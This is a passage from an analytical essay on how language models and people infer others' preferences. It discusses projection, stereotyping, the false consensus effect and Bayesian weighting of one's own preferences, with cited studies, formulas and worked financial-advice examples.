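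They then changed the story but kept its logic, using film genres instead of fruits and waiting instead of walking. The character was now at a foreign film festival, choosing between a film that started in five minutes and one that started in ninety. Someone who applies a single theory to both stories should give matching answers, but GPT-4o's predictions of what the character would do correlated at only 0.48 across the two.

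Muchovej and colleagues also gave the model an action and asked what the character must believe or want. Its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 across the two stories, compared with only 0.18 for desires. The result for desires is more worrying for an assistant that has to infer a user's desires from her actions.

In their last test, Muchovej and colleagues took GPT-4o's predictions of how people with various beliefs and desires would act, and used the reasoning behind Bayes' rule to calculate what it should infer from seeing an action. Its actual inferences didn't match. A more lenient version only required GPT-4o to predict the original action when given the beliefs and desires it had inferred. It fell short of a perfect score there too. They conclude that the model's predictions and inferences are unrelated. This seems too strong for the lenient test, because a model's predictions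 and inferences can be related even if its score is far from perfect.

It is hard to know how much to conclude from tests like these. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025) distinguish between whether a model gives the same answers as people and whether it computes them in the same way. In their comparison, a program that looks up every product in a stored table can give the right answers without having learned to multiply. Powdthavee and Geiger mostly measured whether the answers were right, while Muchovej and colleagues looked for signs of the method behind them.

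Hu and colleagues warn that a model can also fail for reasons unrelated to its understanding of minds. One well-known test describes a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Models that correctly predicted what a character would believe about an opaque bag made mistakes when the bag was transparent. People also did worse on such altered versions, though not as badly as the models. The models might reason poorly about beliefs, but they might equally have failed to work out that the character can see into a transparent bag.

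The film festival has a similar complication. GPT-4o had to account for the fact that the character couldn't see both films, because a two-hour film starting in five minutes would still be running when the second began. Someone might also reasonably treat an 85-minute wait differently from a walk across a room. Some of the mismatch between the stories could therefore come from how the model handles time. That doesn't explain the mismatch between predictions and inferences, which also appeared within each story.

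Muchovej and colleagues tested only one model, which is now old, so their results are a poor guide to what current models can do. Even if GPT-4o lacks a unified theory, that wouldn't mean it simulates people. It might have many separate habits, each tied to a certain type of story. Hu and colleagues mention that researchers have also proposed that people might judge what is in someone's mind directly from observable features, without a theory or a simulation. A model that predicted preferences this way could make many errors, but they wouldn't necessarily lean toward its own preferences.

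### When a model misreads what people chose

Inferring a preference from a choice requires thinking about why the person made it. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) argue that models often skip this step. The researchers told GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B about two invented currencies, Tenits and Tanas, which exchange one for one. They said that people treat the currencies differently and had been found to prefer 12 Tenits over 11 Tanas, 28 over 26, 111 over 109 and 413 over 407. In other sessions, they swapped the currencies' roles.

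Yechiam and Tarabeih regard these choices as uninformative because someone who thought the currencies equally good would make all of them, simply to get more money. GPT-4o nevertheless inferred in every session that people favoured the currency they had chosen. In terms of Bayes' rule, it did not account for people with different preferences making the same choices.

But the mistake is less clear than Yechiam and Tarabeih suggest. Anyone who chooses 413 Tenits over 407 Tanas values a Tana at most about 1.5% more than a Tenit. The choices therefore rule out a strong preference for Tanas but are consistent with a preference of any strength for Tenits. Since the prompt also said that people treat the currencies differently, a careful reader would have some reason to guess that they favour Tenits.

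The models chose for themselves between a sure amount in one currency and a lottery that paid 10 Tenits or 10 Tanas with equal probability. The main result was that they took the sure amount more often when it was in the currency that people had chosen. This tendency was weaker when the sure amount was smaller, but it remained even when the sure amount was half the lottery's value.

In another study, the models read about people deciding whether to accept bets on a coin flip. Qwen gave losses about 1.74 times as much weight as gains after reading about people who avoided such bets, and about 0.94 times after reading about people who accepted most of them. The number of people described in the prompt, 43 or more than 10,000, made almost no difference.

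In these experiments, the model's beliefs about people influence its own choices, which is the reverse of projection. This makes projection harder to identify, because a model whose choices match its predictions about people may have projected its preferences onto them or adopted theirs. A researcher who describes a group to a model before measuring the model's own preferences could easily mistake adoption for projection.

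### Do the two views collapse into one?

Simulation may be a kind of theory-based prediction, although the subtitle of Stich and Nichols's *Folk Psychology*, "Simulation or Tacit Theory?", presents the two as alternatives. People follow rules of grammar that they can't state, so it is natural to say that they know the rules tacitly. A person's decision-making system also follows principles she can't state when it turns her beliefs and desires into actions. By the same reasoning, the system contains a tacit theory of how people decide, and she uses that theory when she runs the system on pretend inputs to predict someone else.

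Heal distinguishes the views by what the predictor is thinking about. If Nadia simulates Omar, she thinks about roads, delays and flights, as he does. If she uses a theory, she thinks about Omar's beliefs and desires and what people with such beliefs and desires tend to do. Her decision-making system may embody principles for getting to an airport on time, but they aren't about people.

Davies and Tony Stone called this problem the "threat of collapse" and connected it to the meaning of tacit knowledge. If tacit knowledge of a theory only requires a mechanism whose steps parallel the theory's reasoning, Nadia probably has it, because her decision-making system is such a mechanism. But she doesn't have it if tacit knowledge requires stored information about minds that she could use to predict people who decide differently from her.

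Baker and colleagues wrote that observers could apply their formula by inverting either a theory of rational action or their own planning, so the mathematics doesn't settle which one people use. They proposed measuring how observers themselves plan in a given setting and testing whether this predicts how they interpret others there. For example, an observer might always walk around walls, even when there is a gap. If she inverts her own planning, she will see nothing odd in an alien that does the same. If she relies on a theory in which agents take the shortest path, she will suspect that the alien is heading somewhere else.

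If a trained network makes the Assistant's choices with its mechanism for predicting people, its "own decision process" is already a theory in use, and the Assistant is one more target for prediction. It would then matter very little whether we called a prediction made with this mechanism a simulation or a theory-based prediction.

The network's prediction about the client could still depend on different things. The network could store general knowledge about savers in one place and the fact that the Assistant is cautious in another, and the prediction might use only the first or both. A researcher could tell these cases apart by retraining the Assistant to like risk and checking whether the prediction changes, without first deciding what counts as a theory. The retraining would have to leave the network's knowledge about savers unchanged.

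## Predicting others from the groups they belong to (the stereotype view)

A network learns some things about particular kinds of saver, such as pensioners or people who work at start-ups. On the *stereotype* view, people often use beliefs like these to predict what someone wants. They put the person in a category, recall what they think members of that category want, and assume the person wants it too. The assistant would be doing this if it chose the 12% fund for its client because she is 25 and works at a start-up.

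Philosophers and psychologists use "stereotype" for any belief about what the members of a group are generally like, though in everyday speech the word usually means a hostile or false belief. "Pensioners prefer safe investments" is a stereotype in the broader sense even if most pensioners do.

### Stereotyping as ordinary mindreading

"Mindreading" is philosophers' term for the everyday ability to work out what others think and want. Philosophers have mostly studied how it succeeds, but Spaulding argues in *Mind Misreading* that they should also study how it fails, because the typical mistakes reveal which methods people use.

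Spaulding distinguishes predictions that aim at accuracy from those that aim at efficiency. Someone on a first date has a lot to lose from misjudging the other person, so he looks for evidence and thinks about it. When little depends on the answer, or when people are tired or busy, they take shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that the other person thinks as they do, and another is to use a stereotype. She regards both as reliable in the right circumstances.

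Stereotypes also affect careful thought. People sort others by age, race and gender almost at once, and then infer traits such as competence or trustworthiness. Spaulding cites estimates that these inferences take between a tenth of a second and about a second and a half, and people make them even when distracted. Anyone who wants to judge a stranger on better evidence therefore has to override a first impression, and a tired person may not manage it.

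People project wrongly when they overestimate how similar another person is to them. They stereotype wrongly when they underestimate that similarity, or when their belief about the group is false or true only of an unrepresentative part of it. Spaulding adds that people can judge the similarity correctly but misjudge themselves. For example, a man who wrongly thinks he has no racial prejudice may think a like-minded friend has egalitarian views that neither of them holds. A language model could presumably make the same kind of mistake if it described itself as neutral about risk but made cautious choices. Its predictions about other people might then match its self-description, so researchers who measured only its choices would miss the projection.

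In *Stereotypes, Theory of Mind, and the Action-Prediction Hierarchy*, Westra explains how a belief about a group could lead to a belief about one person's mind. He argues that stereotypes consist largely of character traits, such as laziness, honesty or aggressiveness. People think of traits as lasting for years and affecting behaviour in many situations, unlike a brief desire such as wanting a drink. In his account, a predictor infers a trait from the group, likely beliefs and desires from the trait, and an action from those beliefs and desires. For example, a predictor could infer from the client's job that she is bold, infer from this that she probably wants large gains and expects to recover from losses, and so predict that she would pick the 12% fund.

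Westra bases this partly on experiments in which people saw the same behaviour but were given different information about who was doing it. In one, sixth-graders judged ambiguous incidents, such as one pupil bumping into another in a hallway. They rated the behaviour as meaner and more threatening when the pupil responsible was black. In another, college students watched two children playing roughly in snow jackets that hid their gender, and saw less aggression when both were labelled as boys. Westra thinks the stereotypes changed which intentions people attributed to the children. He acknowledges, when discussing a similar study, that participants might merely associate a race with wrongdoing and not consider anyone's intentions.

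A language model that has read many sentences about pensioners buying bonds could predict that a pensioner will buy bonds without representing anything she wants. It would be relying on an association between a category and a behaviour, so it might do badly on a question its training text rarely covers, such as whether she would lend money to her nephew's restaurant.

Westra treats his account as an extension of the theory-theory, since a stereotype is a generalisation that can serve as a premise. Spaulding agrees that they are compatible, but notes that neither the theory view nor the simulation view predicts that people will stereotype. Stereotyping is still worth treating separately here because it needs so little information. Nadia based her prediction about her brother Omar on knowing that he doesn't mind waiting. With a stereotype, she could have made a prediction about a stranger at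 the gate from his age and his suit.

### Do people switch between projection and stereotypes?

The psychologist Daniel Ames proposed in 2004 that people start with a general sense of how similar another person is to them, and that the more similar the person seems, the more they project and the less they stereotype.

Ames tested this in three studies that manipulated how similar participants thought they were to the target. Some participants described what they had in common with the target, and others described how they differed. Those who described similarities relied more on their own attitudes, while those who described differences relied more on stereotypes about the target's group. Ames also measured reaction times to study the mechanisms behind these effects.

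A simple formula makes the claim easier to test. Let $s$ be what the predictor would want herself and $g$ what she believes the target's group wants. Her prediction is then

$$p = w\,s + (1-w)\,g$$

where $w$ is the weight she gives to herself. Suppose she would put 20% of her savings into shares and believes that start-up employees would put in 70%. If $w$ is 0.8, she predicts that an employee will put in 30%, and if $w$ is 0.2, she predicts 60%. Ames's claim is that $w$ rises with perceived similarity. A researcher can estimate $w$ only if $s$ and $g$ differ, because a predictor who wants what she thinks the group wants will give the same answer whatever the weight.

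Ishii and Takezawa (2017), in *Strategies for the inference of mental states*, report four failed attempts to replicate Ames's result. Their participants projected consistently whether or not the target seemed similar to them, so the formula's $w$ did not show the predicted fall when the target seemed dissimilar.

Four failures are a serious problem for the idea that similarity switches people from one method to the other. They also weaken part of Spaulding's account, because she cites Ames to explain which shortcut people take. But they don't show that people never stereotype. Ishii and Takezawa conclude that researchers need to keep looking for the conditions that trigger each strategy. Similarity might still matter under conditions their studies didn't create. Brain scans by Mitchell and colleagues offer some support for this, because a region associated with thinking about oneself responded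 more to people who seemed similar.

A later scanning experiment, *Distinguishing Self-Projection from Simulation during Mentalizing* (2015), found a comparable difference when people predicted preferences. Participants judged which of two colours another student or a retired person would like better. Some pairs were two shades of green, which are hard to tell apart in words, and others were different colours, such as green and blue. The researchers expected the shades to encourage simulation and the different colours the use of a theory. Regions along the midline of the brain responded more when the target was a student, regardless of the type of colour pair. Some regions on the right side showed a pattern that fits theory-based prediction. The researchers concluded that people use both methods at the same time.

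Roth and Voskort's predictors also seem to have used both stereotypes and their own preferences. People seem more likely to mix the two methods in varying proportions than to pick one for each target. If so, a person's use of a stereotype is not evidence that she kept her own preferences out of the prediction.

### Hybrid accounts

Many philosophers now think that people use more than one method. Spaulding describes two influential versions of this view. Nichols and Stich, who argued against simulation in 1992, developed an account in 2003 that is mainly a theory view but includes elements of simulation. Goldman's 2006 account gives simulation the larger role but includes elements of theory.

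Psychologists have proposed that people combine the methods through *anchoring and adjustment*, starting from their own attitude (the anchor) and then correcting for how the other person differs from them. Ishii, Takezawa and Tateno (2014), in *Self-projection as anchoring-and-adjustment processes*, suggested modelling projection this way, and said that methodological problems had left little direct evidence that people project at all.

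*Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences* describes three studies designed to test whether people predict others' attitudes by starting from their own and adjusting. Participants judged the attitudes of a similar or dissimilar person and reported their own, and the researchers calculated the gap between the two answers on each item. If people adjust step by step, they should take longer on items where their prediction ends up further from their own view. People who relied on a stereotype instead would have no such reason to take longer.

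In a hybrid account, a stereotype can affect the prediction at several points. Suppose a cautious adviser meets the start-up employee. He may start from his own caution, adjust for what he believes about start-up employees, and adjust too little. Or he may infer from her job that she wants large gains, then simulate what he would choose if he wanted them too. The stereotype then supplies the desire he pretends to have, but his own decision-making process might still weigh losses as it usually does.

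Similarly, when a language model receives a description such as "a 25-year-old who works at a start-up", the description might only partly displace the Assistant's own preferences. If the model's predictions changed with the description, that would show that it uses the category, but the predictions could still be too cautious for every category.

### What models learn from demographics

When researchers ask a model to predict or play a survey respondent, they often describe the person only by demographics, as Song and colleagues did for respondents in Sydney and Dhaka. Because this tells the model almost nothing about the individual, the model can combine its beliefs about the person's demographic groups, fall back on its own preferences, or do both.

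Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, compared this kind of information with a record of what the person had said before. They used data from October 2007 to September 2018 from Debate.org, a website where people argued about topics ranging from God to chess and voted for one side. They kept 5,775 users with at least five recorded stances, written in the form "I agree with the following: Euthanasia should be legal".

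The researchers used the oldest 80% of each user's stances as background and the newest 20% as the test, which gave 26,852 stances to predict. They removed any background stance that was too similar to a test stance, so that a model could not answer by finding the same claim in different words. They then asked nine open-weight models (which anyone can download) whether the user would agree with each test statement. The models included versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen, with 3 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They received no information about the user, only the user's demographics, only the background stances, or both the demographics and the stances.

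The table gives the average accuracy of the nine models, in per cent. Guessing at random would score 50.

| | No information | Demographics | Earlier stances | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All topics | 51.5 | 56.7 | 57.0 | 58.1 |
| Religion | 51.8 | 64.0 | 62.8 | 66.0 |
| Politics | 51.3 | 58.0 | 57.1 | 58.8 |
| Sports | 47.8 | 50.0 | 54.1 | 52.7 |
| Entertainment | 51.3 | 49.9 | 52.6 | 51.5 |

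Across all topics, demographics and earlier stances each helped only a little, and about equally. With both kinds of information, combining the nine models' predictions by vote raised accuracy to 61.7% overall and 72.1% on religion. Malone and colleagues had no human predictions for comparison, so it is unclear whether a person would have done better. The models were also small, and larger ones might make better use of the same information.

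The researchers suggest that demographics help more with religion and politics because these beliefs are closely tied to social identity, while tastes in sport and entertainment depend more on personal experience. This is plausible, but the study's "demographics" included users' self-reported political and religious ideology. Being agnostic is much stronger evidence of a user's view of God than age and income are. The study therefore probably overstates how well a model can predict religious views from demographics in the usual sense.

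One of their examples shows how a model can exaggerate a category. The user, a 23-year-old man, had listed his religious ideology as agnostic, disagreed that "we are the main focus of God" and agreed that people should rely more on logic than on faith. The model's written reasoning referred to his "established atheism" and predicted that he would deny that the universe needs a God to explain it. The prediction may well be right, but the model had treated an agnostic as an atheist. It had also inferred a general outlook from a few stances and then a new belief from that outlook, much as Westra thinks people do with traits.

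Adding demographics to earlier stances made the average accuracy slightly worse in 13 of the 23 topic categories, including sports and entertainment. One explanation is that beliefs about the group crowded out better evidence about the individual. Most of the drops were smaller than two percentage points, though, and many of the categories had few test statements, so chance could account for much of this.

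The condition without information about the user bears more directly on projection. Malone and colleagues interpret the answers in this condition as reflecting the models' estimates of what is common in the population. But a model given no information about a user might also give its own opinion. The researchers didn't ask the models for their own opinions, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations. If a model projects, its predictions should agree most with its own opinions when it has no information about the user, and less as it gets more information.

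### Misjudging an unusual member of a group

A model could keep its own preferences out of a prediction and still be wrong about someone who differs from her group. Suppose a retired teacher asks the assistant which of the two funds would suit her taste. She enjoys risk, but the assistant knows only two things about her, that she is retired and that she once bought a volatile technology fund. The assistant also knows that 10% of retired savers like risk, compared with 30% of all savers.

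If the assistant starts from the figure for retired savers and uses the same chances of the purchase as before (80% for people who like risk, 20% for the rest), Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{0.10\times0.80}{0.10\times0.80+0.90\times0.20}=\frac{0.08}{0.26}\approx 0.31$$

so the assistant puts the probability that she likes risk at 31%. The probability that she wants the 12% fund is then about 38%, and the assistant names the 5% fund. Had it ignored her age and started from 30%, it would have put the probability at 58% and named the right one.

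The assistant did nothing wrong, given what it knew. Most retired people who buy one volatile fund prefer safety, so its method will be right more often than wrong for retired clients. But this client needs to supply more evidence than others do. If each purchase is separate evidence of her taste, buying a second volatile fund would raise the probability that she likes risk to 64%, about the same as for a saver of unknown age who has bought one.

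The cautious assistant that assumed 90% of savers were like itself reached the same two figures by projection. But the two assistants would differ on another client. Suppose 60% of young start-up employees like risk, and one who prefers safety asks for the same advice. If the assistant that relies on stereotypes knows only her group, it calculates a 56% chance that she wants the 12% fund and names that one. It is wrong again, this time by choosing too much risk. The assistant that projects would name the 5% fund and be right, but only because she happens to be cautious too.

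Even an accurate stereotype hides the variety within a group if the model always gives the most likely answer. In the figures above, 26% of retired savers would choose the 12% fund. An assistant that knew only that its clients were retired would predict the 5% fund for all of them and be right 74% of the time, but anyone who used its answers as a survey would conclude that no retired person wants the riskier fund. The stereotype may also be wrong, and post-trained models can roughly double the real differences between groups.

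To detect projection, a researcher needs to test predictions about people whose group is stereotyped as having a different preference from the model's own. If a cautious model underestimates how much risk start-up employees take, the stereotype that they are bold can't explain the error, but a mistaken belief that they are cautious could.

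## When one's own preferences are good evidence and when they cause bias

A researcher who detects projection still has to work out whether it is a mistake. Psychologists have debated this mostly when discussing the false consensus effect, which Roth and Voskort found in predictions about risk.

Ross, Greene and House (1977) named the effect in *The "False Consensus Effect"*. In one of their studies, an experimenter asked 80 Stanford students to walk around campus for half an hour wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent". Each student privately agreed or refused, then estimated what share of students would agree. Those who had agreed estimated 62% on average, and those who had refused estimated 33%. The true figure was 60%. When 104 other students only imagined the request, their estimates were almost the same.

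People can show the effect even when they think they are in the minority. In another study, students imagined that a film crew had recorded them praising a supermarket, and that they were asked to sign a release so the supermarket could use the film in an advertisement. Those who would have signed thought 76% of their peers would sign and 24% would refuse. Those who would have refused also thought most of their peers would sign, but they put the share who would refuse at 43%.

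Ross and colleagues also asked students about their own traits, tastes and habits. As predicted, for 32 of 34 items, students who gave an answer thought it was more common than other students did. Students who preferred brown bread thought that 53% of students did, while those who preferred white bread thought that 37% preferred brown. The differences were small for everyday activities such as playing tennis.

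*False Consensus Effect*, by Zubrod, Berkessel and Kolozsvári, reports that a 1985 meta-analysis of 115 tests found a moderate false consensus effect overall. It also describes a 2024 study in which lobbyists' and journalists' perceptions of public opinion reflected their own views, so working in politics evidently doesn't prevent the effect.

### Dawes's objection

In 1989, the psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that two groups can give different estimates of the same number without faulty reasoning, even though at least one estimate must be wrong. Krueger and Clement (1994) set out his argument in *The Truly False Consensus Effect* before testing it. A student's own choice is a sample of one from the student population. Students who agree to wear a sandwich board and students who refuse have different evidence about what other students would do, so they should give different estimates of how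 many would agree.

Let $p$ be the share of students who would agree, and suppose that at first every value of $p$ from 0 to 1 seems equally likely. This is called a uniform prior. When a student finds that she herself would agree, Bayes' rule makes each value of $p$ more probable in proportion to $p$. Her best estimate of the share is then

$$\frac{\int_0^1 p\cdot p\,dp}{\int_0^1 p\,dp}=\frac{1/3}{1/2}=\frac{2}{3}$$

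By the same reasoning, a student who refuses should estimate 1/3. These figures are close to the 62% and 33% that Ross and colleagues found. In general, someone who starts from a uniform prior and knows of $n$ people, $k$ of whom agreed, should estimate $(k+1)/(n+2)$.

Now suppose both students learn about 20 others, of whom 10 agreed and 10 refused. Counting herself, the first student knows of 11 people out of 21 who agreed, so she should estimate 12/23, or about 52%. The second knows of 10 out of 21 and should estimate 11/23, or about 48%. The gap between their estimates shrinks from 33 percentage points to about 4. It would be the same however the 20 had split, because the two students' counts always differ by one.

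The close match with the original data may be partly luck. A uniform prior describes someone who knows nothing about how students react to embarrassing requests, but Stanford students presumably knew something. The match also comes from averaging the two signs. For "Repent", students who agreed estimated 64% and those who refused estimated 23%. That gap of about 40 points is larger than Dawes's calculation allows even for someone with no other knowledge, but it is imprecise because each group had just 20 students.

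### What people do when they have other evidence

Krueger and Clement reasoned that people who were using their own choice as a sample should rely on it much less once they had a larger sample. They had 222 students read about the sandwich-board study, say whether they would have worn the board, and estimate how many participants had agreed to. The students then imagined meeting one, three and finally 20 participants, all of whom had agreed, and gave a new estimate each time.

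At first, the students who would have worn the board gave estimates 19.8 points higher than those who would not. After they heard about 20 participants, the gap should have shrunk to about 4.5 points, but it was still 14.9. Both groups should also have estimated about 95% by then, but the willing students estimated 67% and the unwilling ones 52%.

This could mean the students gave their own choice too much weight, but they may also have learned too little from other people's choices. Krueger and Clement had another 97 students estimate the share of blue chips in an urn, a task that didn't involve anyone's preferences. After imagining 20 draws that all came up blue, these students estimated 84% on average, which would have been about right after four blue draws. The students who read about the sandwich boards may have been similarly reluctant to learn from any sample, or they may have doubted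 that 20 chance acquaintances were typical.

Another of their experiments compared the two kinds of evidence more directly. Students said whether they agreed that "Criticism or scolding hurts me terribly" and estimated how many people would agree. They then saw the answer of one other student, supposedly picked at random by a computer, and estimated again. A stranger's answer is as good evidence as one's own if both are random draws from the population. But the students' own answers shifted their final estimates by 21 points, and the other student's answer shifted them by less than 10. This is egocentric bias. A general reluctance to learn from samples doesn't easily explain it, because the student's own answer and the other student's were each a sample of one.

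The evidence is mixed. Proto and Sgroi (2011), in *False Consensus in Economic Agents*, describe an experiment by Engelmann and Strobel in which people who learned what others had chosen used that information correctly and gave no extra weight to their own choices. But Proto and Sgroi found a strong false consensus effect among 154 Warwick students offered a £5 bonus for accuracy. Taller students gave higher estimates of other students' heights, even though height is easy to observe on campus.

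Proto and Sgroi suggest that the bias may be stronger when people rely on impressions built up over years than when an experimenter gives them accurate figures. They also point out that people tend to know others like themselves. Learning from one's friends is reasonable as long as one doesn't treat ten similar friends as ten independent samples. A predictor can lean toward her own preference because her friends tend to share it, even if she never consults that preference.

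### How projection can improve accuracy

Most people are in the majority on most questions, so someone who assumes that others agree with her will be right more often than wrong. Krueger and Clement give an example with four actors. Actors A and B each appeal to 70% of film-goers, and C and D each appeal to 30%. If tastes for the four are independent, 65% of people will side with the majority on at least three of them, and 8% will side with the minority on at least three. A person who knows nothing else about the actors' popularity should guess that the ones she likes are the popular ones.

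Krueger and Clement asked 122 students whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, such as "I like poetry", and how common they thought agreement was. For every statement, the students who agreed with it gave higher estimates than those who disagreed. The students were poor judges of which statements were popular, with an average correlation of just 0.07 between their estimates and the true percentages. Even this slight accuracy seemed to come from projection, because the correlation fell to 0.01 when they statistically removed the influence of the students' own answers.

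They concluded that the students would have had no accuracy without projecting. That may be too strong, because they removed the influence of projection statistically rather than having students predict without it. A student who had to ignore her own answers might have made better use of what she knew about other people.

The students also projected too much. Krueger and Clement measured the excess by correlating each student's own answers with the errors in her estimates. Someone who likes Actors A, B and C but not D might estimate that 60% of people like each of the first three and 40% like D. She is projecting, but she doesn't overestimate the popularity of her own tastes overall, and the correlation is slightly negative (−0.17). If she estimates 80% and 20% instead, the correlation is 0.66. Across the 40 statements, the students' average correlation was 0.16. Explaining the bias beforehand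 didn't reduce it, and neither did showing students the correct percentage after each estimate.

Some of this excess may not be egocentric, because the correct percentages came from a national sample and students differ from the nation. In the experiment on criticism, 61% of the students agreed with the statement, compared with 47% nationally. A student who estimated the national figure from what she had seen of other students would overestimate it whether or not she agreed with the statement herself. Such errors would tend to favour attitudes that students share.

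Typical students projected no more than unusual ones, which is probably the most damaging finding. There was almost exactly zero correlation between how representative a student's answers were and how much the student projected. Projection therefore worked fairly well for typical students, while unusual students showed the largest bias.

### How much weight one's own preference deserves

The effect of projection on a prediction can be written as

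$$\text{prediction}=w\,s+(1-w)\,b$$

As in the earlier formula for stereotypes, $s$ is the predictor's own position and $w$ is the weight she gives it. Here $b$ is what all her other evidence indicates about the target, whereas in the earlier formula it was only her belief about the target's group. Projection shifts her prediction away from $b$ by $w(s-b)$.

Suppose an adviser's liking for risk is 8 on a scale from 0 to 10. He predicts a client's liking for risk by giving his own a weight of 0.3 and the level indicated by the client's record a weight of 0.7. For a client whose record correctly indicates a 3, he predicts 0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 3 = 4.5, which is 1.5 points too high. For a client whose record correctly indicates a 7, he predicts 7.3, which is 0.3 points too high. The same weight produces an error five times as large for the client who is less like him.

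Dawes's argument implies a value for the justified weight, which I'll write as $w^*$. If the predictor's other evidence is worth $m$ people, a share $b$ of whom agreed, then counting herself as one more person gives

$$\frac{mb+s}{m+1}=\frac{1}{m+1}\,s+\frac{m}{m+1}\,b$$

with $s$ equal to 1 if she agrees and 0 if she refuses. The justified weight is therefore $1/(m+1)$. A uniform prior is worth two people, one on each side, so $w^*$ starts at 1/3. After she learns about 20 others, it falls to 1/23.

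Egocentric bias is the part of the shift that comes from giving one's own taste too much weight, or $(w-w^*)(s-b)$. If the adviser's taste deserved a weight of 0.1 for both clients, his bias would be 1 point for the first and 0.2 for the second.

### Anchoring and adjustment

Anchoring and adjustment would explain why people give themselves too much weight if they tend to stop adjusting too early. Epley, Keysar and colleagues (2004), in *Perspective Taking as Egocentric Anchoring and Adjustment*, proposed that people adjust in small jumps and stop at the first estimate that seems plausible for the other person.

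An adviser who would put 20% of his own savings into shares might think anything from 50% to 80% is plausible for a client at a start-up. He starts at 20%, rejects 30% and 40%, and settles on 50%. A colleague who agrees on that range but would put everything into shares starts at 100%, rejects 90%, and settles on 80%. Their predictions differ by 30 points because each stopped at the first plausible figure.

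Epley and colleagues tested the account with recorded phone messages. In one, Tom tells a friend that you have to see a certain comedian to believe how hilarious he is. Some students had read that Tom loved the show, and others that he hated it, which made the message sound sarcastic. Students rated the messages on a scale from −1 (sincere) to 1 (sarcastic). Those who judged what Tom meant gave average ratings of −0.52 after the positive stories and 0.61 after the negative ones. Other students predicted how the friend would take the message, and their ratings averaged −0.27 and 0.34.

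The friend hears the same recording in both cases and doesn't know what Tom thought of the show, so the two predictions should have been equal. The students corrected for the friend's ignorance but closed slightly less than half of the gap. In further studies, people made larger egocentric errors under time pressure and smaller ones when they had an incentive to be accurate. These studies mostly concern what people know and perceive, and preferences could work differently.

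In *Anchoring and adjustment during social inferences*, Diana Tamir and Jason Mitchell found the response delays that step-by-step adjustment predicts, but only when people judged someone similar to themselves. People may judge dissimilar others by another method. That would fit Ames's proposal that people project less onto those unlike themselves, although Ishii and Takezawa failed to replicate it.

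*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* (Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, 2025) casts doubt on the explanation that people stop adjusting too early. The researchers tested a formal version of it in four studies with 898 participants. If adjustment takes time, people who have less time should stay closer to the anchor, but the researchers couldn't confirm this, and they recommend discarding the current version of the model. Their anchors were more or less random numbers, not the participants' own views, so the results don't directly contradict Epley and colleagues. But they make it risky to assume that more time or thought will reduce egocentric bias.

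### The conditions for bias

The expression $(w-w^*)(s-b)$ shows when egocentric bias should be large. The term $s-b$ is large when the target is unlike the predictor, which is especially likely when the predictor's own preference is extreme. For example, a predictor at either end of a risk-preference scale can be further from the target, and so make a larger error, than one who prefers moderate risk.

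People may also underestimate how much the person whose preferences they are predicting differs from them. Dunning, Van Boven and Loewenstein (2001), in *Egocentric empathy gaps in social interaction and exchange*, studied sales between owners and potential buyers. Owners value a possession more just because it is theirs, and buyers fail to anticipate this. A buyer and a seller with identical tastes would still want different prices, so a buyer who estimated the seller's price by asking what she would accept could guess too low.

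When a predictor adjusts little from his own preferences, $w$ stays high. Having little evidence about the target raises both $w$ and $w^*$, so its effect on bias is less obvious. If an adviser knows nothing about a client but comes from the same population, his own taste is some guide to the client's. His projection becomes bias only if he relies on it more than one person's taste deserves. If he comes from a different population, knowing nothing about the client doesn't make his own taste more informative, so he should rely on what is typical of clients.

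Vague questions can produce a false consensus effect too. According to *Differential construal and the false consensus effect* (1990), the effect tends to be larger for items that people can interpret in more ways. If one person takes "a risky investment" to mean shares in a large company and another takes it to mean a lottery ticket, they will differ on whether they would buy it and how many others would. Each estimate could be correct for the investment that person has in mind.

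### What weight is justified for a language model

Dawes's argument doesn't apply directly to an assistant. A student who estimates what other students would do is one of them, so her own choice is a sample from the group. The Assistant isn't a member of the population that uses it, and its developers shape its preferences in post-training. If they had trained it to like risk, its users' tastes would be the same. To the extent that the Assistant's preferences come from such training decisions, they are no evidence about users, and $w^*$ is zero.

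Buchanan and Foster found that some models were much more cautious than others, and a saver might consult any of them. If a more cautious model and a less cautious one both projected their own level of caution onto her, their predictions would differ for reasons that have nothing to do with her.

There is still a case for giving the Assistant's preferences some weight. A model learns from human text, so the Assistant probably shares many widespread human preferences, such as preferring more money to less. Its answers might even agree with the majority more often than a typical person's.

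But the model's general knowledge of people comes from the same text, so $b$ should already include most of this evidence. Using the Assistant's preference as well would count it twice. A journalist would make the same mistake if she changed her mind to match a poll and then treated her new opinion as further evidence that the poll was right. The Assistant's preference should get weight only for what it adds to $b$. It might add something if the model had learned a human taste that affected its own choices, but failed to use this knowledge when asked about other people. Using the Assistant's preference could then improve the model's predictions.

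In principle, researchers can measure how much weight is justified. They would take many questions on which surveys show people's true position $t$, and record the model's own position $s$ and an estimate $b$ that makes no use of it. The weight that would have given the smallest squared errors is

$$w^*=\frac{\sum (s-b)(t-b)}{\sum (s-b)^2}$$

The value of $w^*$ is positive if the truth tends to lie on the same side of $b$ as the model's own preference, and zero if the model's preference is unrelated to the error in $b$. Obtaining $b$ is hard because we can't simply tell a model to forget its preferences. A base model's estimates or a statistical model fitted to other surveys might substitute for it, but if $b$ leaves out information the model has, the estimate of $w^*$ will be too high.

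Giving one's own preferences too much weight also matters more for a widely used model than for one person. Human advisers have different tastes, so when many of them make predictions, the cautious advisers' errors partly offset the bold ones'. If one model advises a million clients who all like risk more than the Assistant does, it will underestimate how much each of them likes risk, and averaging its predictions won't help.

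### Telling projection from other errors

The accounts of prediction imply different patterns of error. Suppose that liking for risk, scored out of 10, averages 4 among retired savers, 6 among start-up employees and 5 among savers in general. The table shows what different predictors would estimate for the retired savers and the start-up employees. The predictors that project their own preferences use the true averages but give their own liking for risk a weight of 0.3.

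| | Retired savers | Start-up employees |
|---|---|---|
| True average | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Projection by a cautious predictor (own position 2) | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Projection by a bold predictor (own position 9) | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| Stereotype that doubles the difference between groups | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| False theory that everyone likes risk 1 point less than they do | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Thin evidence, with predictions 30% closer to the general average | 4.3 | 5.7 |

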